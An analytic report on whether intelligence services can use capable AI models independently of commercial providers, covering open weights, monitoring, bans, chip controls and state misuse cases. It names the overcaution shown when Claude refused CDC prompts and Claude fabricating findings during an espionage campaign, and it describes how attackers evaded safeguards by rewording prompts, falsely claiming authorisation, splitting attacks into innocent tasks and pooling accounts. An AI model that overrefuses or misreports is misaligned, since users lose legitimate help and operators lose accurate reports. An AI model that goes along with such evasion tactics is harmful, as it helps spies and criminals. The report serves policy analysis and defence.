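# Whether state intelligence services can run capable AI models without commercial providers

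## What it means to run an AI model without a commercial provider

Large language models are AI programs that learn to write, translate, summarise and code from very large amounts of text. Intelligence services, which collect far more material than their staff can read, took an early interest in them. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, the model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

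Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models on computers they own or rent, and sell access to the models. Such a company, called a provider, can usually monitor what its customers do and stop serving them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models for anyone to download. An intelligence service with the right computers can run one of these models without going through a provider. Its independence then depends on how good the downloadable models are, how much hardware they need and who can get that hardware.

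### How a model runs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns through repeated adjustment during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Running a trained model to get output is called inference. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The network combines the tokens with its weights and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a page of output takes several hundred rounds. Ordinary processors are too slow for large models, so operators use accelerators, chips built for the purpose,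 such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series.

An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as planning, carrying out multi-step tasks and interacting with their surroundings, with little or no human oversight. To search a computer network, an agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. If a commercial provider hosts the model, each of these steps passes through the provider's machines.

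The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with hosts the developer has chosen. Users send text in and get text back, but never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights.

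The download also lacks the content filters and chat window that the provider's customers get, because these belong to the surrounding system. It does include the model's refusals, because training builds them into the weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often remove the refusals easily.

### How a provider watches and controls use

A commercial provider's control over who uses its models starts at sign-up. Customers provide an e-mail address or a telephone number and, for paid use, a payment card or a company contract. The provider can compare these details with those of accounts it has closed. Providers also choose which countries to serve. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its chatbot ChatGPT in China.

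Determined users get past these checks. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Others use someone else's identity. In a criminal case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks.

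Automatic screening catches some misuse that sign-up checks miss. Programs called classifiers score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. On the commercial version of Claude, such safeguards work in real time and sometimes intervene.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, human investigators follow up on leads from the company's detection tools, partners and public sources. They review the activity to understand what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Then they ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers. When they think it relevant, they also share the findings with governments, other threat investigators and the public.

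Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them won, so some bans were mistakes. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it is little help in estimating how many of the accounts belonged to spies.

A provider can therefore see how its model is used, refuse service, cut off access and inform others. An arrangement can remove one of these four powers and leave the rest, so they are best considered separately.

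A provider can see what users ask and what the model answers. With an agent, it may see a whole operation, command by command.

A commercial provider can refuse a single request and leave the account open. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes ChatGPT doing this when a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Refusals also affect friendly users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

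A commercial provider can cut off a user's access entirely, and may do so because of a government's decision. In June 2026, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026), Anthropic stopped access to a model after the Trump administration barred everyone outside the United States from using the company's most advanced models.

Finally, the provider can inform others about a user, willingly or under compulsion. American authorities can demand the content of a user's requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and limited details of a user's identity with a National Security Letter. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 such demands for 2024. Still, this is probably the most worrying of the four powers for a Russian or Chinese service, because its requests reveal what it wants to know, and a company subject to American law holds the log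 of them.

### What intelligence services want models for

Much of the work a model can do for an intelligence service is reading. It can translate an intercepted e-mail from Persian for an analyst who knows only English. It can also sort what the service has collected. Anthropic found that a suspected Russian state operator had used Claude to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and then shut the activity down. A model can also monitor public sources, for example by picking out posts that mention troop movements from thousands of social media accounts.

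The remaining tasks involve breaking into computer systems. A service can have a model search a mail server's code for a flaw that lets an outsider read other people's messages. An agent can also carry out an intrusion by logging in with a stolen password, looking for more passwords and moving on to the next machine.

American agencies want much the same things. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. *Anthropic Refusal*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, also lists simulation and operational planning among the Pentagon's uses.

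Whether a model is capable enough depends on the task. A modest model may translate e-mails well enough but fail partway through an intrusion. Capability also varies between cyber tasks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, and found that on short exercises it matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model released nearly seven months earlier.

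Secrecy gives even friendly services a reason to avoid commercial providers. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, the journalist Erik German (2026) describes an analyst who asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The software looks up classified reports in a restricted library and sends the relevant passages to the model with the question, so whoever runs the model also handles the secret. On an ordinary commercial service, German writes, this material could be used in later training or held in temporary storage that the provider can see. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says open models have an advantage here because the Pentagon could run them on its own machines without having to certify an outside developer.

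### Six degrees of independence

Independence from a commercial provider is a matter of degree. The table lists six arrangements, from least to most independent, and who outside the intelligence service can still see or stop its use of the model under each.

| Arrangement | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | The provider, and authorities that can compel it | The provider, or its government by order |
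| Provider's model on a government-only cloud | The provider, within the limits of contract and security clearance | The provider, through filters or by ending the contract |
| Closed weights installed on a classified network | A contractor, if one runs the machines; the developer cannot | The same contractor; the developer can only withhold later models |
| Open weights on rented machines | The machines' owner, at least in outline | The machines' owner, by closing the account |
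| Open weights on owned machines | No company, unless the service lets one in | No company |
| Model the state trained itself | No company, unless the service lets one in | No company |

A provider can keep a good deal of power over a model that runs in a government-only cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. By the company's own account, it runs the safety software, can update the classifiers, keeps its security-cleared staff involved and can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, such as mass surveillance of Americans. The deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

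Claude also runs on classified Pentagon networks, but its position there is very different. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no technical role after that. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the program cannot intervene. The usage policy still forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

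Most of the technical evidence for this came from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to appear powerless in that lawsuit. The finding still looks solid, because the Pentagon claimed that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation but ultimately produced no evidence for it.

So a model's independence from commercial providers depends less on whether its network is classified than on who operates the software around the weights. An installed copy does not change on its own, and a new version means replacing the whole model, so the developer's remaining leverage is over the next model. Other companies that operate the surrounding software may have more immediate leverage. Claude reached the classified networks through the software firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, which German says operated the platforms that host it. A government can also host a model itself.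 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put OpenAI's o3 model on its own Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

An intelligence service that runs an open-weight model does not depend on the developer, but it may still depend on whoever owns the machines. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both as a download and through Microsoft's cloud. A service that uses Microsoft's hosted version has replaced one provider with another. If it rents bare machines and loads the weights itself, the owner of the machines can still see at least a customer, a bill and a workload, and can shut all of it off. A front company may hide who the customer is, but the owner can still end the access.

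When an intelligence service runs a model on its own machines, no outside company can shut it off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the American government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified systems cut off from all outside networks, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. The paper is right about control, and the same is true for a government that OpenAI would never accept as a customer. The argument does not settle whether the gpt-oss models, which date from August 2025, are good enough for the work.

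An intelligence service that runs another organization's open weights still depends on the publisher. Nobody can take back the service's copy, but the publisher decides whether to release another model, and has already decided which languages the current one handles well and which requests it was trained to refuse. A state that trains its own model makes these decisions itself, but it needs data, engineers and many more accelerators than running a finished model requires, and few states make their own accelerators.

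## Four answers to the question and where they disagree

Writers on AI and security disagree about how much power commercial providers still have over intelligence services. Some believe downloadable models have already ended that power, while others expect it to last as long as closed models stay ahead. A third group thinks control over chips matters more than control over accounts, and a fourth expects a service that leaves its provider to end up depending on someone else. Most of these writers focus on hackers, the rivalry between the United States and China, or countries without an AI industry, so their arguments need some adjusting to fit an intelligence service.

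### Open weights have already ended providers' power

Tom Uren called trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 issue of the security newsletter Srsly Risky Biz. He agreed with a warning just issued by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

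He writes that the downloadable models cannot run a whole campaign unaided but do speed up the work of expert users, and that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best closed models.

Uren is harsher about the safeguards on closed models. His example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the man's working files and found that, in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 had flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude nine. Each time, the man toned down his wording, repeated that he had permission to test the systems, and got what he wanted. Uren argues that authorised security testing and criminal hacking consist of the same steps, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing what the user intends. He adds that the man could now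 do the same with Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model that runs locally.

Uren therefore wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a desktop computer running a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5, which can hack into companies largely on its own. He argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private networks.

If a careless amateur can talk his way past the safeguards, a professional service surely can too, but this example concerns only a provider's ability to refuse requests. Anthropic and OpenAI could still have read the man's sessions and closed his accounts. If he had run Qwen on his own machine, they would have had no sessions to read. The better argument for Uren's conclusion is therefore that local models prevent providers from seeing what a user is doing.

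In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses on that loss of visibility. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Chinese companies do not report criminal misuse of their products, so victims and governments lose a source of warning. In July 2026, for example, intruders used up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwanese government networks for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents ran on.

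Lee's point covers models that Chinese companies host as well as those they publish. A Chinese intelligence service that uses a Chinese company's hosted model hides its requests from Washington, but the company can still see them. A Russian service that does the same reveals its requests to a foreign company, so it has to run the model itself to keep them private.

AI companies' logs are also only one way to catch spies. Lee recounts how, in August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains from a contractor group whose employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security. Human engineers built the group's scanning system before AI agents existed. An intelligence service that runs its model privately still has to reach its targets over a network, where it can leave traces.

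### A lead of months still gives providers power

The case for the providers starts from the capability lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match a closed model's performance. AISI writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this gap "gives advance notice" of when the best capabilities will be available without a provider's protections.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. For some months, only customers the developer accepts can use it. If they include the people who maintain e-mail servers and operating systems, they can find and repair the worst flaws. By the time a hostile service can download an equally good model, it should find fewer flaws left to exploit. The provider therefore only has to keep the capability from a hostile service until those repairs are made.

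In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged frontier models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

AISI makes this argument on behalf of defenders in general, but it also implies that a hostile service has to choose between capability and privacy. To use the best model on the market, the service has to reveal its requests to a provider that may close its account, while a model it can use privately will be some months behind. Providers keep some power over the service as long as both options have serious drawbacks.

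For much intelligence work the choice is probably easy. A six-month lag does not protect a stolen e-mail that older models could already translate. A service that cannot sort a stolen archive today can also try again with a model it downloads next year. The lag matters most in breaking into networks, where attackers and defenders each gain by finding a flaw first. Even there, the extra months help only if defenders use them, and after finding a flaw they still have to get thousands of organisations to install the repair.

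### Chips matter more than accounts

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, focuses instead on the hardware needed to run models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview, he uses the example of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published that month. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop, and American firms make almost all of the accelerators that can run it. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology as its models improve.

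McGuire also thinks chips are easier to control than access to models. Chinese companies have relied partly on distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones, and he doubts that the United States can stop this completely. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, and the companies still need computing power for the rest and to serve their models to customers. He thinks the best response is to cut them off from American computing power.

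McGuire acknowledges that chips are smuggled into China despite the export rules. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written in December 2026 after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had testified before the Senate, he complained that nobody had established how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. He sees the smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules better, and he welcomes new ones that also restrict renting chips abroad.

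Others also think hardware is the place to intervene. Joe Khawam's article for the legal site Lawfare, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects restrictions on models to push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where oversight is weakest. He would instead build oversight into the chips, so that they could prove what they were running and limit unverified work. This would do little about an intelligence service that had already stocked up on ordinary chips, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for his plan.

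In Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Michael Schiffer says he thinks export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI, because developers everywhere build on open-weight models and adapt them. He grants that the controls buy time and impose real costs, especially on chip manufacture. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. He argues that the United States should compete for those developers instead of trying to shut rivals out.

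Schiffer and McGuire are arguing about national leadership in AI, which takes far more hardware than running a finished model for one intelligence service's analysts. Export controls could hold back a country's AI companies for years without stopping its intelligence service from obtaining a few hundred accelerators. The controls would constrain a service more if it wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once, or if it had no good model to download and had to train its own.

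The effect of the chip rules also depends on how strictly Washington enforces them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, compares strict enforcement with a more transactional approach to China. Goujon and Reynolds think a middle path is more likely than either.

### Dependence moves elsewhere

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey doubt that independence is all or nothing. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they ask what exactly a state controls and how much that control costs. They estimate that a country can build its own facilities for running open-weight or licensed models for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so many states can afford to run good models. Very few can afford to train them, because on current trends a single training run for one of the largest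 models will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the country would have to keep spending to stay near the front.

Downloaded weights give a state a fallback that no foreign government can switch off, but most states have to import the chips needed to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient". They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a download site can close as easily as a commercial service, and to own enough machines to run them.

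Part of their argument comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off and watch what passes through. Applied to AI models, this suggests that downloading the weights removes most of the hub state's ability to watch but only part of its ability to cut others off. The publisher's government can no longer see what a foreign service asks the model, but it may still be able to keep the next model, or the next shipment of chips, from leaving the country.

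Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If the releases stop, which could happen soon, a Russian or Iranian service would have to rely on ageing downloads or ask Beijing for access. China's own services could presumably still get the models from the companies that make them.

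Woodward and Rogoyski also answer those who, like Uren, consider controls futile. Even if a restriction eventually fails, they write, "it fails slowly", and a state that loses access for months or years while models improve quickly suffers real harm. Gomes likewise argues that cheaper inference changes the form of dependence without ending it. For instance, a country that buys cheap access to a foreign model no longer needs its own chips, but it sends its data abroad.

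This seems the most accurate of the four answers, partly because it is the most limited claim. It fits small and medium-sized states best, and China worst, since Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models and make some of their own chips. It can also overstate the remaining dependence. A service that cannot get next year's model still has this year's, which works as well as before. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point out that hostile states would not necessarily obey restrictions on open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese models might constrain a British or Dutch service more than a Russian one.

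### What withholding a model does to a well-funded state

Keeping a model's weights private delays only those who cannot get something equivalent elsewhere. Daniel Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunists misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations that protect software and networks. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with hardly any.

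If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. They may build one, steal one, distil one, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign model. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success per unit of time, λ (lambda), so its average wait is 1/λ. For illustration, he sets λ at 0.95 a year for adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 a year for defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years. Where a group has several independent routes, their λ values add up, so a state that can try theft, middlemen and foreign downloads will on average succeed sooner than it would by any one of them.

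The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to the group is q, publishing it at the start raises the group's expected capability at that point by q × e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates and a model equally useful to both sides, publication adds 39 per cent of q for adversaries after one year and 50 per cent for defenders. For a service that needs only three months on average to find a substitute (λ = 4 per year), publication adds about 2 per cent of q after one year. By then, withholding the model has almost no effect on that service, but it still holds back many defenders, as well as opportunists who may have no other way of getting the capability.

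The model also provides a test of the idea that defenders can use a lead of months. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection, and τ (tau) the length of their head start in years. The chance that they finish before both the adversary's substitute and the public release is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and the adversary three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed no more than one time in nine. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need about five months and the adversary about a year, and a head start of 1.72 years succeeds roughly 72 per cent of the time. So a lead of some months may be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how quickly defenders work compared with the adversary.

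Commey then considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Publishing the model with safeguards is better than withholding it when:

Δb + Δh > Δm + ρΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year by using the model, Δb is the change in other benefits, and Δm is the additional misuse by opportunists. ΔI is the one-time loss from releasing a model that nobody can recall, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The formula leaves out the state because the state's capability is the same whether or not the developer releases the model. A developer might still have good reasons to withhold the model, but doing so would not slow that state down.

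The answer depends largely on what counts as an "adequate" substitute. Commey notes that a substitute may be good enough to find flaws in software but not to carry out an intrusion on its own. A provider might therefore be able to restrict a well-funded service in one task but not in another.

None of this makes a general case for publishing weights. Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each was best in some. Controlled access was best in 18.3 per cent, and less often when adversaries found substitutes quickly. But that share ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent depending on how widely he let the assumptions vary, and he chose the values to illustrate the argument rather than basing them on measurements.

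The model also leaves out the possibility of losing access, which is among the things that matter most for intelligence services. In the model, access through a middleman counts as a substitute, and a group that has a substitute never loses it. But a service that reaches Claude through a reseller is still using Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic may notice and close the account. The model therefore cannot show what monitoring or bans achieve against a state.

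It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently, but when Moonshot publishes a model, everyone can download it on the same day. They then differ in how soon they can put it to use, and a national laboratory with a supercomputer has a large advantage over a small hospital.

### The facts in dispute

Nobody quoted here claims that a provider has any control over a copy of a model on someone else's machines. They disagree about how much this lack of control matters, and their disagreement depends on six questions of fact.

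- What has provider monitoring stopped? Uren would expect it to have inconvenienced hostile services at most. Evidence that bans ended operations, and did not just move them to another model, would count against him. So would cases where a provider's warning reached the victims in time.

- How large is the lag? AISI's range of four to seven months is close to the estimate by Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Both compare closed and open-weight models by date. As Commey points out, a gap between release dates is not the time a particular service needs to get a substitute working.

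- How much hardware does a useful model need? OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Moonshot recommends 64 or more for Kimi K3. If the smaller kind of model is good enough for most intelligence work, McGuire's argument loses much of its force.

- Who can get that hardware? China has its own chipmakers and a record of smuggling, but the answer may be quite different for Iran or North Korea. It also matters whether a service can rent what it cannot buy.

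- What do services already do? If hostile services keep opening accounts with American providers although they could download a model for free, they presumably get something from those accounts that is worth the risk of exposure. A widespread move to local models would support Uren and Lee.

- What can outsiders still withhold? Candidates include the next model, more chips, repairs and expert help. Woodward and Rogoyski's view carries more weight if a service feels the loss within months than if its old copy serves it well for years.

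## What provider monitoring has caught and what bans achieved

Foreign intelligence services, or people working for them, have repeatedly been customers of American AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published accounts of such users and of the bans that followed. Most of the public evidence on whether monitoring works comes from these accounts, and the companies have an interest in the answer.

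### The campaign Anthropic found in September 2025

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

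The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They built software around it that split each attack into small technical jobs, passed these to several copies of Claude and tracked the results across sessions. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

A person first entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In one example this took one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted what it found by its intelligence value. In another example it copied a database of user accounts and created a hidden account for later use. Claude worked on this for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty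 minutes on it.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases the estimate on the pattern of requests, which at the peak numbered in the thousands and came several per second. The figure therefore measures the amount of work, and people still chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to take. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

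Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts stressed how ordinary the tools were. Most were open-source programs that anyone can get, but the coordination and volume were new. Such software could presumably direct another capable model just as well.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran unnoticed.

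Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had already given other teams access to the victims' networks for longer-term spying. Only the victims could remove those teams, so the notifications were probably more useful than banning the Claude accounts.

Anthropic said publicly that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, as Fortune (2025) reported. It did not publish the evidence, and Beijing denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

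### State-linked users found in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was the Russian operation mentioned earlier, which used Claude to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

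The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It used Claude to research targets, run phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the intrusions and keep its access to stolen accounts. Its agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and reworked the malware until they no longer did.

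Monitoring caught this group only after it had succeeded many times. The group had taken e-mail from at least eight organisations, exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stolen the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It had also taken more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

Most of the other state-linked users wanted help with surveillance or propaganda. The table lists the main cases, with Anthropic's confidence in each attribution where stated.

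| Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | What they used Claude for | How far they had got |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Finding and recruiting people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units | In conversation with targets; no confirmed recruit |
| A China-based operation aligned with the government | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Producing reports daily |
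| Chinese municipal police and a local state security bureau | Tracking petitioners at home and dissidents abroad | Producing reports daily; the bureau had written a staff manual |
| A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Briefings that scored foreign news by political sensitivity | Processing 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| Two units tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) | Surveillance software and analysis of opposition accounts | A browser extension that harvested users' identities was in use |
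| An Iran-linked user | Targeting handbooks on American naval forces, from public data | Had compiled names, ship identifiers and known flaws in shipboard systems |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | A covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Running about 300 fake social media accounts; effect unconfirmed |
| A Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic, linked to a unit under SVR control | Radio propaganda, forged documents and tracking of opposition politicians | On air every day |

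The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how similar groups used the company's Gemini models in late 2025. The Chinese group APT31 had Gemini analyse software flaws and plan tests against particular American targets. UNC795, also Chinese, used Gemini several days a week for help with its code. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up jobs and salaries at defence companies.

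The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports some heavier use. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code worked. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices, which would hide where the group's intrusions came from.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets it found, but it seldom says how far a group's operation had progressed. In the cases where it does, the bans do not seem to have prevented much. A Chinese group called Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on people in Pakistan, and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. Another group, which Google could not identify, used Gemini to look for e-mail addresses and then sent phishing e-mails to all of them.

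In February Google had not seen any state group gain a breakthrough capability from AI, but that assessment is now out of date. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September Google had found criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In November Google titled its next edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

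OpenAI's cyber cases from 2025 resemble Google's early ones. *Cyber threat actors* (OpenAI, 2025) describes bans on accounts, potentially linked to North Korea, whose users were researching intrusion tools, phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. In another case, OpenAI disabled accounts it connected to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The users had used its models to write network-scanning scripts, ask about telecoms infrastructure and get ideas for attack code from reports of software flaws. The more recent campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to help plan, was propaganda and involved no hacking.

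### What a ban leaves in place

Banning an account does not disable software that the model has already written. An independent consultant in Bamako, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system called Lakana 360. Anthropic found that the system monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs on the service's own premises with local models. Anthropic closed the consultant's account and acknowledged that this stopped further design work but did not affect the system itself.

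A Chinese defence researcher had made similar preparations. Anthropic linked the researcher to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researcher used Claude to write about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software also connected to a model the researcher ran on an internal network. The researcher presumably still had both after the ban.

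Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists, some of them linked to military institutions, hidden access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. The operator had access again within days.

Some state groups prepare for bans. Google saw a Chinese group, UNC6201, test a script that automatically registers premium accounts and passes the sign-up checks. UNC5673, another Chinese group, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that losing one has little effect.

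Bans still cause the user some disruption. A group that loses its accounts has to set up new ones and may lose work stored with the provider. The Russian group's automated workflows depended on Claude Code, so the group would have had to restore its access or adapt them to another model. But none of these reports measures how long the delay lasts, and it may be very short for an intelligence service with spare accounts.

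### An attacker who relied on DeepSeek

Unit 42, the research team of the American security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China, who had several AI models to choose from. The team describes the hacker as an opportunist and does not name a state sponsor, so the case is only indirect evidence about intelligence services.

The hacker mainly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, connected to an open-source agent program and directed through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent found a published flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and scanned 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because of how the owner had configured that installation. The agent then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of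 the 25,209 Chinese systems that ran n8n and found three with vulnerable versions, but these required a login that the agent did not have.

The hacker carried out all the confirmed intrusions manually, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and running commands on 11 servers that hosted a programming tool. Palo Alto Networks attributes the agent's failures to the targets' settings, so the failures are not evidence that DeepSeek was too weak for the job.

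The hacker had also set up two American tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, through a proxy service. The surviving Claude Code history contains ten entries, nearly all of them connection tests. Folders of attack code showed signs of Codex use, but no conversations survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 got in touch, it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's. There is no sign that Anthropic refused any requests or closed an account.

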